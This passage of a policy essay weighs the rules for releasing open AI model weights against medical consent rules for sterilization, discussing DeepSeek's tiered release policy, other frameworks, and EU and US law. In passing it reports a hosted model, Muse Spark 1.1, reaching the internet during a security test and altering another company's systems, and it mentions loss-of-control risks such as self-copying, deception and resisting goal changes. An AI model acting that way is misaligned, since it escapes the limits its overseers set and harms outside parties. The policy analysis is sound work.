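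The type of birth seems to matter more than insurance. In Philadelphia, by the study's counts, about 90% of the women who asked for sterilization and had a caesarean got it, compared with 30% of those who gave birth vaginally. (The paper's text states this the wrong way round.) A woman having a caesarean is already in an operating theatre, while the others need a separate operating slot and staff. *Medicaid policy change and the association between insurance and postpartum permanent contraception* (Dotson, Pleasants and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that obstacles unrelated to policy remained common in West Virginia after the state changed its Medicaid policy. Abolishing the wait would help the women who miss the deadline, but hospitals would still turn many others away.

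### The case for keeping the rules

Coercion continued after 1978. Between 2006 and 2010, more than 140 women had publicly funded tubal surgery in California prisons. ACOG reports incomplete consent forms, violations of the waiting period, unwanted operations, and heavy pressure from prison and hospital doctors. Canada's national society of obstetricians still saw a need to condemn coerced sterilization publicly (SOGC, 2024).

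The consent form and the waiting period failed to protect the women in the prison cases, but they gave investigators a standard and records to check against it. Staff at the Office of Population Affairs also audit the forms, and the government can refuse payment for a violation or stop funding a programme where abuse is widespread.

Poverty can also narrow a woman's choices, even when nobody threatens her. ACOG reports that women with public insurance or none are about 1.4 times as likely to have been sterilized as privately insured women, but cannot say how much of the difference reflects preference. Johnsen and Sweeney, in *Female sterilization in the life course*, found that women without a college degree are more likely to be sterilized and, among women who are sterilized, more likely to have the operation by age 30. Eeckhaut, Sweeney and Feng (2018), in *Desire for Sterilization Reversal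 Among U.S. Females*, estimated that 15% of sterilized women who had not finished high school wanted a reversal in 2006–2010, compared with 3% of those with a bachelor's degree. In 1995 the figures were 9% and 8%.

The evidence on Medicaid itself is weaker. In *Desire for Sterilization Reversal*, women whose operation was free or paid for by Medicaid had nearly twice the odds of wanting it reversed, but the result just missed statistical significance. Women treated at public facilities had about half the odds of wanting a reversal.

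All this supports protecting poorer women from pressure and bad advice much more than it supports a 30-day wait. A month's delay does not help a woman pay for an IUD, or stop a doctor from recommending surgery more readily to poor patients. *Permanent Contraception and the Federal Consent Process* (Cox Bauer, Anschutz and colleagues, 2024) argues that the federal requirements make unequal access worse. The study of unwanted births proposes offering decision-making tools to every patient, whatever her insurance. It seems better to keep the interpreter, the ban on taking consent during labour and the promise about benefits, extend them to everyone, and make the wait easier to shorten. ACOG is less sure that anyone knows how to do this without allowing coercion to return, and the prison cases are a reason to take that doubt seriously.

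### Does possible regret justify refusal?

Some doctors refuse to sterilize patients who are young or have no children. According to MDedge's *Summaries of Must-Read Clinical Literature, Guidelines, and FDA Actions*, ACOG's 2017 opinion called it "ethically permissible" to sterilize such patients on request, which left doctors free to refuse. In its 2024 statement, ACOG rejects thresholds based on age or having children, discourages routine referral to a mental health professional first, and advises doctors who are in doubt to side with the patient.

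The case for refusing is stronger than this suggests. ACOG itself acknowledges that the ability to factor long-term goals into complex decisions may not fully mature until the mid-twenties. A doctor who has met patients desperate for a reversal has a decent motive for trying to prevent another such case.

A doctor who refuses to sterilize anyone aged 30 or younger turns away about four women who would not have regretted the operation for each one who would. Judged only by outcomes, this policy does more good than harm only if each of the four loses less than a quarter of what the regretful woman would have lost. That is quite possible, because a woman who is refused can ask again in five years or find another surgeon, while a woman who regrets the operation may never have another child. On this view, irreversibility counts in favour of the doctor's caution.

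The argument fails because the doctor is not entitled to weigh regret against frustration for her. Any regret or frustration would be hers, and nobody else knows how much each would matter to her. ACOG borrows the phrase "dignity of risk" for this, and holds that taking away a person's authority to decide is a worse wrong than letting her make a decision she may regret. The philosopher Paddy McQueen argued similarly in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2017 that respecting someone as autonomous means allowing choices that person might later regret, provided they are justified when made. Doctors already accept this in the opposite case, when a patient wants infertility treatment. They do not refuse it on the grounds that the patient may regret having a child, although having a child is at least as permanent as sterilization.

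Possible regret does justify asking a patient about her reasons. ACOG reports that dissatisfaction is most likely when a patient's reason was something other than wanting no more children. If she is giving in to a partner, the doctor should address that pressure. If she wanted an IUD but could not pay for it, the doctor should help her find a cheaper one. The Hastings Center's *Requests for Sterilization, Abortion Bans, and Reproductive Justice* discusses a harder case, in which patients probably asked for surgery out of fear after the *Dobbs* ruling. A choice made in fear of a law can still be carefully thought out, and ACOG advises doctors to trust these patients.

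A refusal on grounds of conscience is different, because nobody has to perform an operation that violates their beliefs. ACOG asks doctors who object to sterilization to tell the patient early and either offer an alternative she accepts or refer her to someone else. She can then still choose sterilization, even though that doctor won't perform it.

### People who never agreed to the release

A developer's consent to publishing weights does little to justify the release, because most of the danger falls on other people. If a hacker uses the model to steal a hospital's records, the patients may never have heard of it. The people most exposed to a biological attack would have no dealings with the company.

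The developer cannot get consent from everyone a release would affect. It does not know who they will be, and requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban. If one person in a million objected, there would be about 8,000 objectors among the world's eight billion people. The same rule would block hosted models, new roads and most other large undertakings. It would also block withholding the weights, since a clinic that could have used the model to find holes in its own network never agreed to go without it. Missing consent therefore cannot show that a release is wrong, but the developer still needs a justification other than its own acceptance of the risk.

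The autonomy objection to a higher bar is strong in medicine but has little force for releasing model weights. ACOG's case against age limits depends on the patient risking her own future, and the dignity of risk does not extend to risking a stranger's life. When a government or a company's own policy delays a release, it does not override anyone's authority over their own body.

The developer still has a weaker claim, which is that freedom to publish matters, for software as for other work, and a government should have good reasons for restricting it. But serious danger to others is the usual example of a good reason, and sterilizing a competent adult rarely poses such a danger.

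Medicine also raises the bar when consent becomes doubtful. For a competent adult, ACOG recommends a good conversation and no thresholds. For a prisoner, who may fear punishment for a wrong answer, it recommends special oversight and ideally a record that she had asked for the operation before her imprisonment. For an adult who lacks the capacity to decide, the doctor has to consult a surrogate, and the law may require a judge. An open-weight release is closest to this last case, because somebody has to decide on behalf of people who cannot. It is harder, though, because a surrogate tries to do what is best for one person, while a developer has to weigh people with opposing interests and stands to profit from one of the choices.

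The option-value example leaves this out because it added up benefits and losses no matter who received them. A patient who gives up her fertility for security bears the loss and gets the benefit herself. When a developer exposes some people to fraud so that others can have cheaper software, a positive total doesn't give the people who lost a reason to accept it. Governments also put some people at risk for the benefit of others when they build a road, but most people who risk being hit by a car also use roads. The people whom criminals target with a published model may benefit much less from it.

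The autonomy objection still applies to risks that users take on themselves. If an engineer downloads a model knowing that it sometimes gives bad advice, and only the engineer will act on that advice, a developer that withholds the weights for the engineer's own good acts like the doctor who refuses a competent patient, and warnings would be more appropriate. The case for a higher bar therefore rests on harm to third parties and to users, such as children, who cannot properly consent.

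### What the people who would benefit can ask for

If it matters that the potential victims of a release have not consented to it, it also matters that the people who would benefit have not consented to its refusal. These people include hospitals that must keep their data on their own machines, speakers of languages that no large company serves, and researchers who need to study the model's internals.

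The Medicaid rules protect poor women from unwanted surgery but also obstruct those who want it, which shows the danger of designing a safeguard with only one group in mind. Restrictions on weights can likewise harm the people they protect. A small hospital is an easy target for hackers, so it has an interest in keeping powerful hacking models away from them. But it may never get into a vetted programme like Project Glasswing, and it would have the most to gain from a capable model it could run for its own defence.

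Such a hospital has no right to the weights, because needing a tool does not entitle anyone to expose strangers to a risk of mass death. Its claim is that whoever decides must count its loss, look for another way to meet its need, and reopen the question when the evidence changes. Supervised access for defenders might meet most of that claim. If the likely harm from release is small and no substitute exists, the hospital's claim should usually win.

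Someone also has to speak for both groups. For sterilization policy, ACOG suggests involving patients who obtained the operation, patients whose doctors refused it, those sterilized without their consent, and those who chose it and regret it. A developer could similarly consult defenders denied access to restricted models and organisations that AI-assisted attackers have hit. The developer would learn of losses that its own staff are likely to miss, but consulting these groups would not amount to obtaining their consent. A company's internal committee, such as the one DeepSeek has announced, also cannot agree to a risk on behalf of outsiders who did not choose its members.

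An elected government has a better claim to give that consent, but only for its own citizens, and published weights can be copied to any country. The American order to Anthropic in June 2026 deprived customers abroad of a service, and they had no vote in the decision. A government that allowed a dangerous release would also be deciding for foreigners, and no later order could reverse their loss.

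## Set the bar and the approval procedure

For now, developers mostly decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to publish. In a 12-page policy summary posted on 3 December 2026, DeepSeek said it will approve hosting and publication separately, with stricter conditions for publication.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek defines loss of control broadly, to include models that copy themselves, deceive people or resist changes to their goals. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026), a *Beijing News* article, lists three questions the company must answer in each area: what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the available protections reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The answer to the last question can differ depending on whether the company hosts the model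 or publishes its weights.

DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the leading models available only through a controlled service. This comparison puts the model in one of three tiers in each area, regardless of its overall ranking.

| Tier | The model's ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
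| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading controlled models | A red-line analysis, protective measures, consideration of a staged release, and the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading controlled models | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and the committee's approval |

In every tier, DeepSeek must also test the model without the guardrails on its servers.

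A red line is an outcome the company will not accept. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that DeepSeek based its analysis on an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, with five types of red line across the four areas. The analysis should establish how close the model would bring someone to one of those outcomes.

For each danger, DeepSeek will record its severity, its likelihood, the uncertainty of the estimate, how much this release adds to the danger, and how much successive releases have added in total. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) also reports that at L2 the company should prefer protections that still work after publication. This favours removing dangerous material from the training data over adding another filter to the server.

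If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not go ahead. Its options include pausing the release, using a different version of the model or removing the dangerous ability (魏, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线*).

### A model that is dangerous in one area

Suppose a developer that follows this policy has a model that is well behind the best open models in biology, manipulation and loss of control, but solves 92% of the tasks on a hacking test. The strongest open model solves 80%, and the leading closed model solves 90%. These figures are invented, and a real assessment would use several tests.

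Under the policy, the model is L1 in three areas and L3 in cyberattacks, and the L3 rating determines what happens to the weights. This is sensible because an average over the four areas might make the model look unremarkable, even though it could help a criminal break into a hospital's network.

The developer could still host the model if its filters and account checks kept the risk acceptable. To publish the weights, it would have to show that the risk stayed clear of the red line without those protections.

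It could also try to remove some of the hacking skill. If the model then scored 85% on the hacking test, it would be L2 and still need a red-line analysis and the committee's approval. At 79%, it would be L1 in every area and need neither. No hacking test is precise enough to justify treating 79% and 80% so differently. Getting the score that low can also be hard. Kimi K3.1 Pro still scored 81% after Moonshot tried to remove its hacking skill.

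The model could also reach L1 without any changes. Suppose that six months later the leading closed model scores 95% and a competitor has published an open model that scores 93%. The developer's model, still at 92%, is now below the strongest open one.

This is reasonable if the tier is meant to measure what a release adds, because attackers can already download a more capable model. But if the competitor's model has crossed a red line, the developer could publish one that is almost as dangerous without doing a red-line analysis, because L1 does not require it. An L1 rating means only that a more capable open model exists, so the standard assessment would have to detect the danger.

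### How Concordia AI and Z.AI would judge it

For Tse and colleagues, the bar depends on conditions in the world as well as on other models. They assess the danger from where people will run the model, who might misuse it and what it can do after modification. A release crosses the threshold when that danger exceeds what society can withstand.

They set a lower capability threshold for open weights than for hosted models because publication lets people run the model where nobody monitors it and makes it available to every kind of attacker at once. The attackers don't all need to be skilled, since a professional team can remove the safeguards and repost the altered model for ordinary users to download.

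They would also judge the invented model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it. ChinaTechNews says DeepSeek's guardrail-free test strips away external protections, which would leave the model's trained refusals in place. A model that refuses many hacking tasks might score 70% on such a test and count as L1, even if a fine-tuned copy solved 92%. Tse and colleagues consider worst-case tests of fine-tuned copies necessary before publication.

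The results place the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights if the risk from altered versions is also broadly acceptable. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or widen it in stages, for example by hosting the model or letting vetted researchers work with it. In the red zone, the developer should suspend the release and reassess the model.

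A model that matches the best closed models at hacking would probably be yellow or red today, given the recent rise in AI-assisted attacks. It might become green if most organisations learned to install security fixes within days. If defences get worse or a new technique makes the model more dangerous after publication, the developer can reclassify it as red but cannot recall it, so everyone else has to respond to the added risk.

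The zones are a better guide than DeepSeek's tiers to whether a release is acceptable, because a model does not become safer when a competitor publishes a less safe one. But the zones are harder to apply, because Tse and colleagues recommend a holistic judgement and give no formula for combining the four considerations. Two careful developers could therefore put the same model in different zones.

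### Standards from outside the company

*Beyond the Binary* would take more of that judgement away from the developer. It proposes making openness proportionate to demonstrated safety and having public AI safety institutes lead the work on risk thresholds and test methods. It recommends safety cases, in which a developer makes precise claims about a model and supports each with evidence and argument. Formal international standards would be preferable, but *Beyond the Binary* argues that the process of setting them is too slow for AI.

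If a model above the threshold would be useful to science, the developer could let credentialed researchers download the weights. The proposal borrows this idea from medical databases such as UK Biobank, which vet applicants and require them to keep the data secure. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that doesn't give them access to the weights.

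The hypothetical model would probably go to vetted researchers under this proposal. Medical data can leak too, but leaked weights would make the model available to every attacker. *Beyond the Binary* also accepts that future models may become too capable for any form of open release to be safe, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

The three approaches settle different parts of the decision.

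| | DeepSeek | Concordia AI and Z.AI | *Beyond the Binary* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Tests without server guardrails, plus a red-line analysis from L2 upwards | Worst-case tests of altered copies and comparison with existing models | Tests against specific threats, possibly set out in a safety case |
| Tolerated risk | A safety margin at L3, with no number | A judgement about four considerations, with no number | Thresholds that safety institutes still have to develop |
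| Who approves | An internal committee from L2 upwards | The developer, with an outside audit for models beyond the closed frontier | The developer, under standards set by others |
| Delay | No minimum | No minimum, but a red-zone release stops until reassessment | No minimum, with restricted access above the threshold |
| Public record | Test summary and reasons in the model card | Model card, technical report and evaluation data | Documented test methods, but no detailed rule for publishing decisions |

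### How release rules fail

A rule without a number is hard to enforce. DeepSeek does not define how large a safety margin must be, so a committee under pressure to release a model could accept a smaller margin than it did the year before. Outsiders would have trouble showing that the committee had broken the rule.

A clear number can also mislead if it measures the wrong thing, as ACOG's old formula for sterilization did. A hacking score has a similar weakness if the test leaves out the skill that an attacker needs most.

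Even a good test needs enough attempts. Suppose an altered model tries 20 times to break into a simulated network and fails every time. At 95% confidence, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 5% would take 59 failures in a row. Before testing, a developer should write down how many attempts it will make and which results would stop the release. It can still use judgement about dangers that the test misses, but it can't quietly change the standard after seeing the score.

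Another weakness is that the people approving the release may want it to happen. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the ethics committee will draw its members from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and may invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek also requires its model evaluation teams to be independent of the teams that manage releases. This should help protect the test results from pressure, but the committee that interprets them will still consist mostly of employees.

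A seven-member committee may also provide little more protection than a single reviewer if its members tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each member has a 20% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous release, and the majority decides. If they judge independently, the committee will make that mistake about 3% of the time. If they all rely on the same briefing, the figure could be close to 20%. Giving an outside member access to the full evidence and the power to stop a release would help.

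Liu doubts more generally whether companies will keep voluntary safety commitments when these conflict with commercial interests. A developer can also change its policy. 观察者网 noticed on 4 December that DeepSeek's document had disappeared from the company's website, a day after it was posted, and described the contents from copies that users had saved. The removal does not show that DeepSeek has abandoned the policy, since the company may have been correcting it, but outsiders cannot hold a company to a rule that they can no longer find.

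The procedure can also fail more slowly, because the reference models improve each year. Reviewers could use DeepSeek's record of what successive releases have added to see how far the risk has risen, but the tier still depends on the models available at the time. One fix would be to require a red-line analysis at L1 whenever the strongest open model has crossed a red line.

A delay can also pass without anyone learning anything. At L2, DeepSeek has to consider a staged release but does not have to carry one out. A fixed delay would not necessarily be better. Medicaid's 30-day wait ends on a set date regardless of what the patient has learned, and Z.AI's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 ended the same way.

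For the invented model, a wait would be more useful if its end depended on test results. The developer could let security teams use the model on their own networks, then hold back the weights until software makers had fixed the serious flaws found and a repeat test showed that the model could no longer exploit them. Tse and colleagues also recommend retesting the affected parts when a developer changes the training data, the tools a model can use or the way it releases the model. A developer that has tested a model only for hosting should therefore not rely on those results to publish the weights.

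Secrecy makes all of these failures harder to detect. *Beyond the Binary* cites Meta, which released its Llama 4 models without a public assessment under its own safety framework. DeepSeek promises to disclose more. Each model card should summarize the test results and give the reasons for the release, but according to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek does not promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin.

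Some of that analysis should stay private, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help attackers. But a developer could publish its limits, the results and the vote, and give the full analysis to a public safety institute.

### When should a government block a release?

A careful developer cannot stop a less careful one from releasing a model. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as potentially able to help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published an updated version of R1 that did better on general benchmarks. *Beyond the Binary* acknowledges that those benchmarks differ from Anthropic's undisclosed tests, so R1 may not have been as dangerous, but there was no common standard for comparing the two models.

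A government can set one bar for every developer within its reach, but it needs a stronger justification for blocking a release than a company needs for keeping its own weights private. The government is overriding someone else's choice, and if it is wrong, the mistake affects every developer under its authority.

On dri.es, Buytaert demands extraordinary evidence only for blocking a release, and supports other rules, which should apply to whoever can still prevent the harm. Developers would test their models, download sites would check where files came from, and companies that build products would limit what a model can do without human approval. A government could block a release only if these measures could not prevent a serious danger in time.

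The danger would also have to be catastrophic, meaning mass deaths or systemic harm on a similar scale. Fraud and ordinary abuse would not qualify. The hypothetical hacking model might therefore fail DeepSeek's test for publication without giving a government grounds to block it. If the model could help criminals steal hospital records, the developer should hold it back. To ban it, a government would need clear evidence that it could do something worse, such as shut down power across a country, and evidence that a ban would help even though similar models exist.

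The best reply to Buytaert is that evidence may come too late. *Beyond the Binary* warns that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake, and Buytaert accepts that release may be the last time anyone has meaningful control. In July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that an open model had reached the catastrophic level, but thought one eventually would.

How strong the evidence should be depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose that wrongly blocking a safe model costs society B, and that publishing a dangerous one causes a net loss of L. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous and a ban would prevent a share e of the loss, the government should block the release when:

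p × e × L > (1 − p) × B

The table gives the chance of danger above which blocking does more good than harm.

| Size of L compared with B | If a ban prevents all of the loss | If a ban prevents a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9% | 50% |
| 100 times | 1% | 9% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 1% |

If clear evidence means a 75% chance that the model is dangerous, requiring it is right only when the loss a ban would prevent is at most a third of B. For a danger that could kill many people, the prevented loss would be that small only if the ban hardly worked, so Buytaert's standard of proof is too high on these numbers.

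But a threshold of 1% or less would let officials block almost anything, because no test can rule out such a small chance. An official could cite an imagined catastrophe to protect a favoured company from competition, which is one of Buytaert's worries about strict regulation. The possibility of abuse belongs in B and could be a large part of it.

Buytaert's question about whether a ban would work holds up better. As the right-hand column shows, a weak ban needs much stronger evidence of danger to justify it. Buytaert requires clear evidence that the release would make a disaster much easier, not that one has happened, and tests can sometimes provide that evidence beforehand.

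A mistaken ban also does much less harm if it lasts two months than if it is permanent, especially if people can use a hosted version in the meantime. It would therefore be reasonable to let a government order a short pause on suggestive evidence, so that independent testers could examine the weights, but to require clear evidence for a lasting ban. The pause should end automatically unless the government can show what the testers found. Otherwise, officials could turn it into a lasting ban by renewing it.

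### What the law requires now

The EU's AI Act exempts openly licensed models from some documentation duties, but not models that pose what the law calls systemic risk. Tse and colleagues summarise the main duties of those models' developers as evaluating the models, testing them against deliberate attacks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and protecting the models from theft. Once a developer publishes the weights, protecting them from theft no longer matters and reporting incidents becomes harder.

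A company can show that it meets these duties by following a voluntary code of practice. *Beyond the Binary* explains that the code acknowledges the problem of monitoring open models and puts more weight on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to users. Someone who modifies a model can also take on a developer's duties if the changes significantly alter its abilities or systemic risk.

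None of this requires a developer to get official permission before publishing. The Act does let the European Commission demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. That power can stop the use of a hosted model, but for open weights it would be effective mainly before publication.

American federal rules were weaker as of August 2026. President Biden's 2023 order set reporting requirements for developers of advanced models, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Little is public about the voluntary safety review his administration later introduced. MacCarthy writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that the review apparently excludes open-weight models.

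That would set a lower bar for the release that nobody can undo, whereas doctors set a higher bar for sterilization than for reversible contraception. MacCarthy cites Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model that reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should exempt the model from the same rigorous testing.

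Users may remove an open model's safeguards after publication, which makes it more important to find out beforehand what the model can do without them. This answers the common objection that testing an open model is pointless because its safeguards can be removed. MacCarthy's reply to that objection, that people can sometimes defeat the safeguards of closed models too, is true but weaker.

MacCarthy would also ban models that fail the review. Critics say such a ban would stop law-abiding American companies while criminals downloaded the weights from abroad. MacCarthy points out that many people rely on Hugging Face to get the weights and on large cloud companies to run them, and that American law can apply to both. Enforcing the ban through these companies would deter casual misuse but do much less to stop a well-funded group with its own computers.

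The United States also cannot prevent a Chinese developer from publishing weights in China. It could, as MacCarthy suggests, make safety testing a condition of selling models to American customers, much as Medicaid makes its waiting period a condition of payment. But a developer that releases an open model for free may have few sales to lose.

Most leading open models are Chinese, so China's rules may matter more. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the government has not decided how to balance openness and control. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping encouraged open-source AI, but in the same speech he called for greater awareness of risk and for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster warns against reading that encouragement as permission for every release. If Beijing required approval for releases, a single decision there could affect what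 people everywhere can download.
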